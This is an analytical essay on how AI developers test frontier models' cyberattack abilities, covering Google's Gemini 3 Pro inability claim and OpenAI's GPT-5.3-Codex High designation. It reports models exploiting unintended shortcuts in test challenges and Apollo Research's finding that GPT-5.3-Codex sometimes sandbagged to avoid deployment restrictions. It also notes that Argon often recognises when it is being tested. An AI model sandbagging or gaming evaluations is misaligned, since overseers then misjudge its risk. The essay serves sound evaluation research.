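Anthropic moved its cyber tests towards real software. In April 2026, it was considering whether to report CTF results at all, and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no Cybench result among its cyber capability tests, which are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. These are harder than the old CTFs, but they are still mostly component tests because they measure finding or exploiting software flaws, not carrying an attack through a network. They do distinguish models again, with Anthropic reporting that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them. Scoring discovery and exploitation separately also helps show where models differ. The trade publication SecurityWeek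 reported that, on the OSS-Fuzz test, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into exploits.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company's existing task tests, even those it rated hard, as "mostly saturated" for some recent models. Its new end-to-end tests, the Scenario Evaluation Suite, chain many tasks into operations modelled on real attacks, and remained "fully unsolved" by every model the company had tried.

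A suite on which every model scores zero has the opposite fault, a floor effect. The evaluator cannot rank the models or see how close any of them is to succeeding. A saturated component test and an unsolved scenario suite together place a model's ability somewhere between the two, which can be a very wide range. A model that fails only at the last step of an operation would get the same two scores as one that fails at the first. Google's cyber results for Gemini 3 Pro have this weakness unless partial progress is also known.

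Models soon scored differently on Irregular's scenarios. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the company's benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Later solve rates on a nine-challenge subset were 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5, according to *It was in the system card*, onyxdigital's blog post about Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

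FrontierCyber, which Irregular released in June 2026, uses real phones, databases, online services and networks with many of their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no vulnerabilities and does not tell the model where to look. Each challenge sets a starting position and a goal, such as reading the messages on a phone. The model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden value that only the completed attack reveals. In one early run, a model combined several previously unknown flaws in a mobile device to reach private information. Irregular has described such results in general terms but has not yet published scores.

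This design should leave room for models better than today's best to score higher, and for challenges on up-to-date systems it greatly reduces the risk that a model has memorised the solution. It also makes the results harder to interpret, because without a planted flaw nobody knows beforehand how difficult a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as the programming language and the amount of earlier security scrutiny, then revises the estimate after seeing how models perform. It also records partial progress. For example, an app with a unique name might be installed on a phone. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past a barrier.

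Real systems also change. Once a vendor learns of a flaw and publishes a fix, the same challenge may become impossible, or a model may be able to look up the answer. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the suite and at the same time, and warns against comparing a June run with a September one. Failures are also less informative than on a CTF, because a fully updated phone may have no flaw that anyone could exploit from the given starting point. Since a single failed challenge is weak evidence of inability, Irregular judges a model by its results across the whole suite.

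## Failure on the whole task read as inability: Gemini 3 Pro

Google treated a failed end-to-end test as evidence of inability when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The model had solved nearly all of Google's hardest component tests in cybersecurity and none of the end-to-end attacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks and was acceptable to deploy.

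### Two sets of challenges

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, describe the approach behind Google's component tests. They studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's files on real breaches, and chose seven common types of attack. These include phishing, malware and zero-day attacks (those that exploit undisclosed flaws). For each type they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, money or skill. They then took 50 unpublished challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs that required the skills needed at those stages. Twelve were hard, meaning even experienced practitioners would find them challenging.

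Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model in that study, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and only one of the hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. By November 2025, Google was reporting results on a set of the same size, also with 12 hard challenges. Its Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

Part of that last jump may come from the test conditions. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps per attempt than earlier models and had extra tools, including a custom web search. Google warns that these differences rule out a strict comparison. The number of attempts does not explain the gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts at each challenge (75 versus 100).

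On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both as intended. Google counted them as solved because that was the more cautious choice. Without them the score would be 9 of 12, still well above 6.

Google had expected the first set to become too easy and had commissioned a second one from the same outside company. The second set has 13 challenges that each simulate a full attack and together cover all seven attack types. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13.

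The score on the first set put the model above Google's alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached. Google's framework at the time then required the company to assess how close the model was to the critical level and plan a response. If Google had found that the model had reached that level, it would also have had to make a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough (a safety case) and review that argument internally before release. Google found that the model had not reached it, but kept its cyber safeguards on as a precaution. These include filtering users' requests and training the model to avoid giving concrete help with an attack.

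### From the zero to the threshold

A model reaches Google's critical level in cybersecurity when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. The definition does not require the model to carry out an attack on its own.

Google published the test result and the conclusion without spelling out the steps between them. To get from one to the other, four things have to be true:

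1. The 13 challenges are a fair sample of the attacks that the threshold is about.
2. The testers came close to the best performance that Gemini 3 Pro could give.
3. Zero out of 13 is enough evidence that the model would rarely complete such an attack.
4. A model that rarely completes such an attack alone cannot give attackers enough uplift to reach the threshold.

The statistical evidence is better than 13 challenges might suggest. The step from attacking alone to uplift is much weaker.

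### What the challenges cover

The second set is broad for its size. It covers all seven attack types, which Rodriguez and colleagues chose because they are common, can do serious damage and are likely to become easier with AI. This makes it a better sample of real attacks than a test built around a single network.

But each type is covered by few challenges. With 13 challenges across seven types, at least one type has only a single challenge, unless some challenges belong to more than one type. Failing one challenge is very little evidence that a model can't carry out a whole class of attack.

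The difficulty of the challenges matters more than their number. A model that fails challenges easier than real high-impact attacks would presumably fail the real attacks too, but if the challenges are harder than many attacks that could cause severe harm, a model could fail all 13 and still be dangerous. Google describes the set as harder and more realistic than the first set and outlines a typical sequence of stages. But the November report doesn't describe the individual challenges or give human completion times, so readers have to take Google's word that the difficulty is right.

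### How hard Google tried

Google made a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities. If the model produced a badly formed command, Google's program returned the error and let the model try again up to five times. Google also checked samples of transcripts for failures unrelated to ability, such as broken tools or errors in the test environment. Automated checks found no examples of sandbagging, although Google mentions reading transcripts by hand for this purpose only in its tests of AI research and misalignment.

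Results from the next model give some evidence that more computing would not have helped. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for Gemini 3 Pro's successor, reports cyber results for Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing on each answer. Even with a lot of computing, Deep Think appeared no more capable in cybersecurity than the ordinary mode, and it did considerably worse once Google took the cost into account. Because this is a different model and the card does not name the challenges, the result makes a computing shortage less likely but does not rule it out.

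Google did not report how far the failed runs got, or whether a hint would have made them succeed. It could have rerun the challenges with a network map or the name of the relevant flaw, as RangeFactory did with its own ranges. If a small hint had turned many of the failures into successes, which the published zero does not rule out, an attacker who could supply that hint would have had a very capable assistant.

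### What zero out of 13 shows

If a model can solve a share *q* of all tasks like these, the chance that it fails *n* of them in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. That chance is at least 5% when *q* is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 21% for 13 tasks. So if the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar attacks, failing all 13 would be compatible with a model that can solve up to about a fifth of such attacks.

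The evidence about the 13 challenges themselves is much stronger, because Gemini 3 Pro had many attempts at each. Google's range of 10 to 200 attempts covers all its models, and Google does not say whether Gemini 3 Pro's figure of 75 also applies to the second set. The table shows the 95% upper bounds for 10, 75 and 200 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts per challenge, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt on one challenge | Highest plausible average rate across all 13 |
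|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If the figure of 75 applies, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on average in fewer than one in 300 attempts at these challenges under Google's conditions. Bad luck can't plausibly explain the lack of any successes. But the bounds hold only for the same model with the same tools and instructions. A better tool or a hint from a human could change the outcome of all 75 attempts at once.

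How strongly the score of zero suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is below the critical level depends on what a model at that level would score. If such a model would solve 30% of the challenges on average, it would have only a 1% chance of solving none of the 13, and Google's result would be strong evidence. If it would solve 10% on average, it would still score zero about a quarter of the time. Google did not publish what score on the second set would correspond to the critical level, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures.

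### A test of autonomy for a threshold about uplift

Google's own model of cyber risk focuses on the cost of attacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. It wrote that AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of key skills.

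The end-to-end test gives no credit for partial automation. A model could do nine-tenths of the work in every attack, get stuck at a step that a specialist could finish in an hour, and score 0 out of 13, even though it would have saved the specialist most of the work.

Rodriguez and colleagues had already estimated which phases of an attack take the most resources. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

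| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | Builds the malware or exploit | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to get in | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | Gets the malware or exploit to the target | 8% | 4 |
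| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |

Weaponisation is the most expensive phase, and Google's component tests measure something close to it. Google's example of a task from the first set is developing an exploit for a known vulnerability. If a model halved the cost of weaponisation and reconnaissance but didn't help with anything else, the average attack would cost about 28% less, and the same budget would pay for 38% more attacks. The halving is hypothetical, but a model that solves 11 of 12 professional-level challenges without help could plausibly save an attacker a lot of work.

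By the same estimates, 64% of the cost of an attack would remain even if weaponisation cost nothing, so a model that helps with only one phase cannot make attacks cheap. It would need to help with most phases. The survey's costs are also those of a skilled professional. For a group without that skill, the main obstacle may be that none of its members can carry out some phases, and then a model's ability to work alone matters much more.

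Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measuring the savings directly. Evaluators would compare the model's time on a task with a human's, record how often it succeeds, estimate how much expertise its user still needs, and check how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score". Google's November report contains no such score, only counts of challenges solved. It also omits the experts' estimates of what AI could automate and how large a saving would count as "sufficient uplift".

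This omission is odd because Google had just changed its method to deal with the problem. It wrote that its updated assessments focus more directly on the additional harm a model might cause in the real world, rather than mainly on capability in isolation. Testing a model on a simulated network with no human partner measures capability in isolation. The result may be good evidence about harm, but someone has to explain how the two are connected.

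### The timing, and Mowshowitz's objections

Google began to rely on the second set in its public case for inability just as the model was close to solving all of the first. If the hard challenges in the 2025 paper are the same ones, the first set went from nearly unsolved to nearly all solved in less than a year. Google's explanation for the switch is reasonable, since it had anticipated the problem and other developers were also replacing their old tests. The switch would be much more suspicious if Google had started designing a harder test only after seeing the score of 11.

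Even a new test needs a pass mark before anyone runs it. Without one, outsiders cannot know whether two solved challenges, or seven, would have led Google to the opposite conclusion. The alert threshold does not settle this, because the Gemini 2.5 models had already crossed it while solving half as many hard challenges as Gemini 3 Pro. Google also gave no earlier model's results on the second set, so readers cannot see how quickly Gemini models were approaching their first success. In one sentence, it called the results "preliminary" and wrote that they "confirm" that Gemini 3 Pro is below the critical level.

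Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Gemini 3*, a review on his blog thezvi. He thought the model had passed the old test and Google had then reassured everyone with a new test, "which we aren't showing you at all". He also thought Google had missed the significance of the two shortcuts. He considered a model that uses shortcuts to beat hacking challenges more worrying than one that solves them as intended.

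Mowshowitz has a point about the shortcuts, since a real attacker would also take whichever route worked. But if the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, as Google's experts judged, using them is not evidence of much extra skill. He also overstates Google's finding by writing that it had "confirmed" the model could have succeeded with the shortcuts closed. The experts inferred from the transcripts that this was likely, and Google does not describe rerunning the challenges to check.

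Mowshowitz concluded, partly from Anthropic's recent reports of cyberattacks, that Gemini 3 probably provides "substantial cyberattack uplift" and that Google was downplaying this. Yet he also wrote that he did not believe Gemini 3 had a frontier safety problem, and he did not call its release a mistake. These views are compatible because a model can give attackers substantial help without causing severe additional harm, and Google's threshold is about severe harm. He mainly criticized Google for not showing enough of its evidence for a reader to check where the model stood.

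### The case for Google's reading

Google's cybersecurity experts reviewed the results, rather than relying on the zero alone, before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level. Outside testers used their own methods on a slightly earlier version of the model. They found it faster than people at some well-defined tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, but less successful at hard tasks. Google considered this consistent with its own results.

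The best defence of the conclusion is that the model would help only experts carry out damaging attacks. The damaging attacks in Google's study were whole operations, so if Gemini 3 Pro gets stuck somewhere in every multi-stage attack, even with dozens of tries, its user has to know how to get it moving again. Few people have that skill, and those who do could already do much of the work themselves. The model would then save them time, and Google could reasonably judge, much as it did in its biology assessment, that time savings alone would not cause severe additional harm.

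This defence works better for novices than for skilled groups. A team that already has an experienced operator doesn't need the model to find its own way through a network. It needs exploits, scripts and research, which are close to what the first set tests. If lack of time stops such a team from attacking more targets, saving time is a form of uplift. Google could have tested this by giving the 13 challenges to experienced operators, half of them with Gemini 3 Pro and half without, and comparing how long they took and how many they solved.

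Keeping the safeguards on reduced the harm that a mistaken conclusion could cause. If the model was at the critical level, users still met filters and refusals, but Google would not have made the formal safety case, which includes assessing whether those safeguards were strong enough for a model at that level. Google could also have used its "cannot rule out" designation, as it had at first for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in another field. The November report does not explain why the cyber evidence for Gemini 3 Pro was clear enough to make that designation unnecessary.

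The claim that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out these attacks alone is well supported by what Google published. The claim that it gave attackers too little help to reach the threshold rests mostly on expert judgement that outsiders cannot examine.

### What Google reported about later models

In November 2025, Google hoped to publish more about the second set. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published three months later, gave no score for either set. Google DeepMind reported that the model's cyber capabilities had increased and reached the alert threshold, but still fell short of the uplift required for the critical level. For more detail on the tests, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the stronger model solved any of the 13 challenges.

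Gemini 2.5 Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, which left Google without the safety margin that the threshold provides. Google therefore did extra cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its decision again depended on unpublished test results.

In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests but called the brief summary "rather unacceptable" for a model that might be at the frontier. He also quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who argued that safety frameworks should account for how much computing a user might use. Brown suggested asking what a model could do with, say, $1,000 of computing and a very good set of tools. A failed test would then support a claim of inability only up to a stated budget, a more precise claim than Google made for Gemini 3 Pro.

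Google revised its framework in April 2026 but left the definition of the cyber threshold unchanged. It raised the recommended security for models at that level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups that might steal or alter them. It also created a lower tier, the "Tracked Capability Level", for risks that are significant but not severe. It set one for biology and one for misalignment, but none for cybersecurity. The framework therefore still had no category beyond the alert for a model that gives hackers substantial help without reaching the critical level, as Mowshowitz believed Gemini 3 did.

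The revision also lets Google update the threshold after an alert if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense when an alert comes too early. But Google would be relying on the same expert judgement both to decide that the model is far from the critical level and to change the threshold. Publishing the old and new thresholds would let outsiders see whether the margin below the critical level had shrunk.

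When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, it restricted access more tightly. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, it first gave the model only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Google said that Argon could find, validate and patch critical software vulnerabilities on its own. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes the company's plan to give trusted defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails. These limits show that Google took the model's hacking skills seriously, but a company can limit access without deciding that a model has reached its critical level.

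Google also disclosed more, publishing a 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whereas the cyber result for Gemini 3.1 Pro had taken up one row of a table. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz approves of the length but often cannot tell what the scores mean. He writes that the safety summary in Argon's model card "cannot rule out various thresholds". If the cyber threshold is among them, Google moved from claiming inability to making a precautionary designation in less than a year.

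Mowshowitz also reports that Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being tested, and he found evidence both for and against this affecting its results. A model that recognises a test could fail it deliberately. A zero on an end-to-end test would therefore be weaker evidence of inability for such a model than it was for Gemini 3 Pro, unless the evaluators could show that the model had been trying.

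## Passing every benchmark read as a reason for precaution: OpenAI's cyber assessments

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to receive the safeguards it reserves for models at its High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High. But the model had passed all three of OpenAI's own cyber benchmarks, and under its rules the company could no longer rule High out. The model completed none of the multi-stage attacks that Irregular gave it.

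### What High means and how OpenAI tests for it

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale. It can do this by automatically carrying out whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that are useful in real attacks. A model that fails partway through a network attack could therefore still be High if it can find and exploit such flaws without much help.

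OpenAI also studied past incidents in which attackers caused severe harm in either of these ways. It concluded that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It uses one benchmark for each skill.

| Skill | Benchmark | What counts as success | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
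| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional CTFs | One solution in 12 attempts | Tests isolated skills along a scripted path |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench | Average success on a single attempt, over three runs | Covers only web applications |
| End-to-end automation | Cyber range | One success in 16 trials | Lacks the defences of a hardened target |

On CVE-Bench, the model gets a general description of its task but no description of the vulnerability and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical trouble setting up the other six.

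Each benchmark has a canary threshold, a score that OpenAI expects any model at High to reach. When earlier models missed at least one of these scores, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership judged them below High. A model that reaches all three scores gets the High safeguards, even though OpenAI considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The text of OpenAI's system cards does not give the passing scores.

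None of the three benchmarks measures whether a model can consistently complete a whole operation. CVE-Bench measures consistency, but only on single flaws that OpenAI's own experts consider relatively straightforward. The range tests whole operations, but a model that fails 15 of 16 trials still passes the scenario. A model could therefore meet every canary threshold while rarely finishing an attack. This leniency makes sense in a test meant to rule out danger, because nearly every dangerous model should pass it, but it also makes passing all three benchmarks much weaker evidence that a model is High.

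### How earlier models stayed below High

OpenAI introduced the cyber range with two scenarios in the April 2025 system card for its reasoning model o3. It replaced its CTF set with a harder one for ChatGPT agent in July and expanded the range to five scenarios for GPT-5 in August. Results that OpenAI later published for each scenario show that GPT-5 failed all four that it was scored on. One of them required little more than using valid accounts to move to another machine and gain higher privileges there.

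Three months after GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a main reason was compaction, a method that lets a model keep working after filling its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Cyberattacks produce long logs, which fill the window quickly. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows. On the full range, which then had eight scored scenarios, the model passed six, failed one and got partial credit on one.

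The component test results kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High. OpenAI wrote that the model's CTF and CVE-Bench scores were both strong but below the threshold. In Irregular's tests, the model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of 6 hard ones, slightly fewer than GPT-5, which had solved 11 and 1. Irregular saw no sign that the model could automate either of the capabilities in OpenAI's definition of High.

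Yet the two sets of tests showed different amounts of progress. On OpenAI's range, the new model passed all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed, while Irregular found no improvement. Compaction may explain much of the difference, because Irregular had little time to experiment with it and did not make full use of it. The Safety Advisory Group seems to have seen the problem, since it recommended harder cyber tests and asked OpenAI to keep making sure that outside testers could bring out a model's full abilities.

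GPT-5.2-Codex followed in December with OpenAI's best CTF results yet. VentureBeat reported that it scored 87% on CVE-Bench, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a close second. It still did not reach High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with cyber operations at scale. The model also passed only 8 of the 11 scenarios then on the range, one fewer than its predecessor.

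In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 80% of attempts at vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a month earlier, and on 79% of simulated network attacks, up from 37%. Irregular had compaction switched on this time, so the model itself may not account for the whole increase. A successful attempt at a vulnerability challenge cost $5.90 on average. But GPT-5.2-Codex solved nothing on Irregular's end-to-end benchmark, CyScenarioBench.

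Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex calls this the "composition gap". Irregular thought the model had the individual techniques but could not reliably order and adapt them over a long attack. It added that finding the model's upper limit might require other tools or prompting. OpenAI and Irregular both found missing capabilities in December, so both sets of results were consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep the model below High.

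### What changed with GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, three points more than GPT-5.2-Codex. If OpenAI used the same passing score for both models, it was above 87% and no higher than 90%. The new model only matched its predecessor on the CTFs, so GPT-5.2-Codex's result there would also have passed. The only shortfall OpenAI had named in December was consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench.

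Three points is a small difference on this test. Three runs of 34 challenges make 102 attempts, so GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded about 92 times and GPT-5.2-Codex about 89 times. If both models had the same chance of success on every attempt, the newer one would still finish at least three successes ahead about 29% of the time. Luck probably matters less than this, since a model tends to solve some challenges every time and others never. Still, OpenAI described the two models as performing comparably on CVE-Bench.

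Any passing score will separate some models that are almost equal, and a threshold would be useless if OpenAI waived it for narrow passes. Because the model passed narrowly, the change from "not High" to "cannot rule out High" did not require a large jump in consistency. OpenAI put more weight on the model's results on the range, where it passed 12 of 15 scenarios.

Two of those scenarios show why. In one, Medium Command and Control, the model must direct a captured machine through another machine with an unstable connection. The plan is simple, but carrying it out takes a lot of guessing, waiting and checking which channels still work. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model it has observed that can do this "reliably", but gives no success rate. OpenAI built the other scenario, Firewall Evasion, for models with web access because the attack relies on a vulnerability from 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex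 found the vulnerability without web access by probing the service.

Experts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open- and closed-source software. On hard tasks, the model was still making progress after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). These results are directly relevant to the part of OpenAI's definition about discovering vulnerabilities, but they do not prove that the model meets it, because experts were guiding the work and OpenAI does not say how serious the bugs were.

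### What the range table shows

OpenAI's published pass rates are 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had added four scenarios since December, which lowered the older models' rates, so the improvement is clearer when the old and new scenarios are separated.

| Model | Passed, of 11 older scenarios | Passed, of 4 new scenarios | Published rate |
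|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | not fully tested | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

The 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking is 7 out of 15, which counts the four new scenarios as failures. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the same figure in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card that it had not fully evaluated the older model on those four. Some testing suggested that the model would be unlikely to pass them, so OpenAI assumed that it had failed and called the result a lower bound. The model passed 7 of the other 11 scenarios, or 64%, which is the score OpenAI had published in December. Treating 47% and 80% as like-for-like scores overstates the progress between the two models.

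GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more scenario in the older set than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. OpenAI's claim of "a clear step up from prior models" therefore depends partly on the two new scenarios that GPT-5.3-Codex passed and on how it passed them.

The text and table in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card also conflict on Leaked Token, a scenario in which the model uses access to a messaging service to obtain passwords and reach other systems. According to the text, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve it, but in the table that model fails and GPT-5.2-Codex passes. In December, OpenAI had called GPT-5.2-Codex the first model to solve it, which supports the table.

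The confusion may go back to November. In a footnote to the original result, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partial credit because the model had succeeded by exploiting a mistake in the set-up. GPT-5.2-Codex also used an unintended route but received a full pass. If OpenAI had counted both as passes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have passed 10 of the 11 older scenarios, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex. If it had counted neither, GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed 7.

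OpenAI then fixed the flaw that GPT-5.2-Codex had exposed, so GPT-5.3-Codex was tested on a different version of Leaked Token. GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on it is not good evidence that the model lost an ability. Excluding that scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, with no new failures. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 6% of the time, compared with 22% when Leaked Token counts as a loss. The evidence of improvement over GPT-5.2-Codex is therefore stronger than the full table suggests, even though the improvement over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is smaller.

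The failures matter more for the definition of High. In EDR Evasion, the model has to discover what the network's security software detects and avoid it, and too many alerts lock it out for a time. GPT-5.3-Codex failed this scenario, which is one of the closest on the range to a "reasonably hardened" target. It also failed CA/DNS Hijacking, which requires forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that the model still fails the hardest scenarios of this kind. OpenAI's case for High is therefore weakest on the part of the definition that covers whole operations against defended targets.

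### Irregular's results on the same model

Irregular also measured evasion, which means avoiding monitoring and security controls. A nearly final version of GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 52%. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% and GPT-5.2-Codex 68%, down from 79% in December, when it was tested with a different agent program. If the same model's score can move by 11 points when the test conditions change, the newer model's 18-point lead is hard to interpret.

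CyScenarioBench is meant to test the ability to combine such skills. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the benchmark's design, the company's staff begin each scenario by studying a real attack and writing down the attacker's decisions and constraints. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes with the conditions for each step, and then build a new simulated organisation where a model can try those routes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training.

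Some of these environments require much more than breaking into machines. They can contain simulated employees who vary in how easily they are deceived, meeting recordings from which the model must extract a password, and monitoring tools that respond to an attack. A model may have to keep up a false identity over several conversations or backtrack from a dead end. Irregular admits that its simulations are still artificial, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse and may miss gradual decline.

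GPT-5.3-Codex often made partial progress, for example by identifying a plausible way in. But according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" or to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. OpenAI drew nearly the opposite conclusion from tests on the range, where it saw the model sustain "coherent progress through multi-step operations", even with incomplete information. Irregular considered GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

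Both tests are end-to-end but gave opposite results, so a gap between component and end-to-end performance cannot fully explain the difference. Much of it is probably due to how difficult the tests are. CyScenarioBench adds human targets, responsive monitoring and false trails, which are mostly missing from OpenAI's range. A model could plausibly plan well enough to complete most of the range but none of CyScenarioBench's scenarios.

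### Why the passes outweighed the zero

OpenAI published Irregular's zero in its system card without explaining how much weight it gave the result, but its decision follows from how canary thresholds work. If every model at High would pass a benchmark, failing it rules High out. CyScenarioBench is not one of the canary benchmarks, and OpenAI has not claimed that every model at High would solve some of it. A model that has reached the threshold could still score zero on a test harder than the threshold.

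OpenAI's definition of High is another reason for precaution, because a model that cannot complete a campaign might still meet it by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. CyScenarioBench is poor evidence of whether a model can do that. Irregular's conclusion leaves room for concern, since it judged GPT-5.3-Codex effective at "easing bottlenecks" when a task is clearly defined, especially in vulnerability research. Easing a bottleneck is less than removing it, but nobody has published a test that shows when a model has done more than ease one.

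Irregular may also not have gotten the model's best performance. It allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and told the model to work on its own, but GPT-5.3-Codex often stopped to ask for hints or gave up, and Irregular had to restart it. The government testers observed that the model could make progress for tens of hours, so a larger budget might have helped, though nobody reported trying this on CyScenarioBench.

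Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, is another possible explanation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. In some cases, its written reasoning mentioned avoiding deployment restrictions. Apollo did not report this behaviour in cyber tests, so the finding is more a reason to interpret any failed test with care than an explanation of this one.

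OpenAI's own study of past incidents raises a serious objection to its reasoning. OpenAI says that severe harm, including harm through vulnerability discovery, has always required end-to-end attack automation. If that skill is necessary and GPT-5.3-Codex lacks it, the model isn't High, however good it is at finding flaws. CyScenarioBench tests that skill at least as directly as the range does. If OpenAI had chosen CyScenarioBench as the benchmark for end-to-end automation, GPT-5.3-Codex would have missed a canary threshold and stayed below High.

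OpenAI could answer that the range is a better match for the minimum skill an attacker needs, and that past attackers worked without models like this one. To settle the point, it would have to show that a model able to cause severe harm might well score zero on CyScenarioBench. As an invented example, suppose the chance that GPT-5.3-Codex was High was 30% before anyone saw Irregular's result, and that 95% of models below High would score zero. The result lowers that chance to about 10% if 25% of models at High would also score zero, and to about 2% if only 5% would.

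Whether 10% or 2% is low enough to go without safeguards depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If wrongly going without them would be 20 times as bad as applying them needlessly, OpenAI should apply them whenever the chance of High is above about 5%. With the invented figures, that means applying them at 10% but not at 2%. A reader can accept that Irregular's zero is evidence against High and still agree with OpenAI, but only by assuming that a sizeable share of dangerous models would fail Irregular's test too.

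### The cost of being wrong

If GPT-5.3-Codex was below High, people doing legitimate security work, such as penetration testing and malware analysis, bore most of the burden of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to withhold some information on techniques used in both attack and defence. It also monitors conversations and sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. Logged-in users get the advanced cyber capabilities by default, but frequent users of them must verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

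The monitor produces many false alarms. On a set of test cases, it caught 89% of the model's answers that it should have flagged, but only 24% of the answers it flagged should have been flagged. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, including borderline ones and some that had fooled an earlier version, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI accepts the false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges, but warns that they add to the reviewers' workload and could delay the discovery of real attackers.

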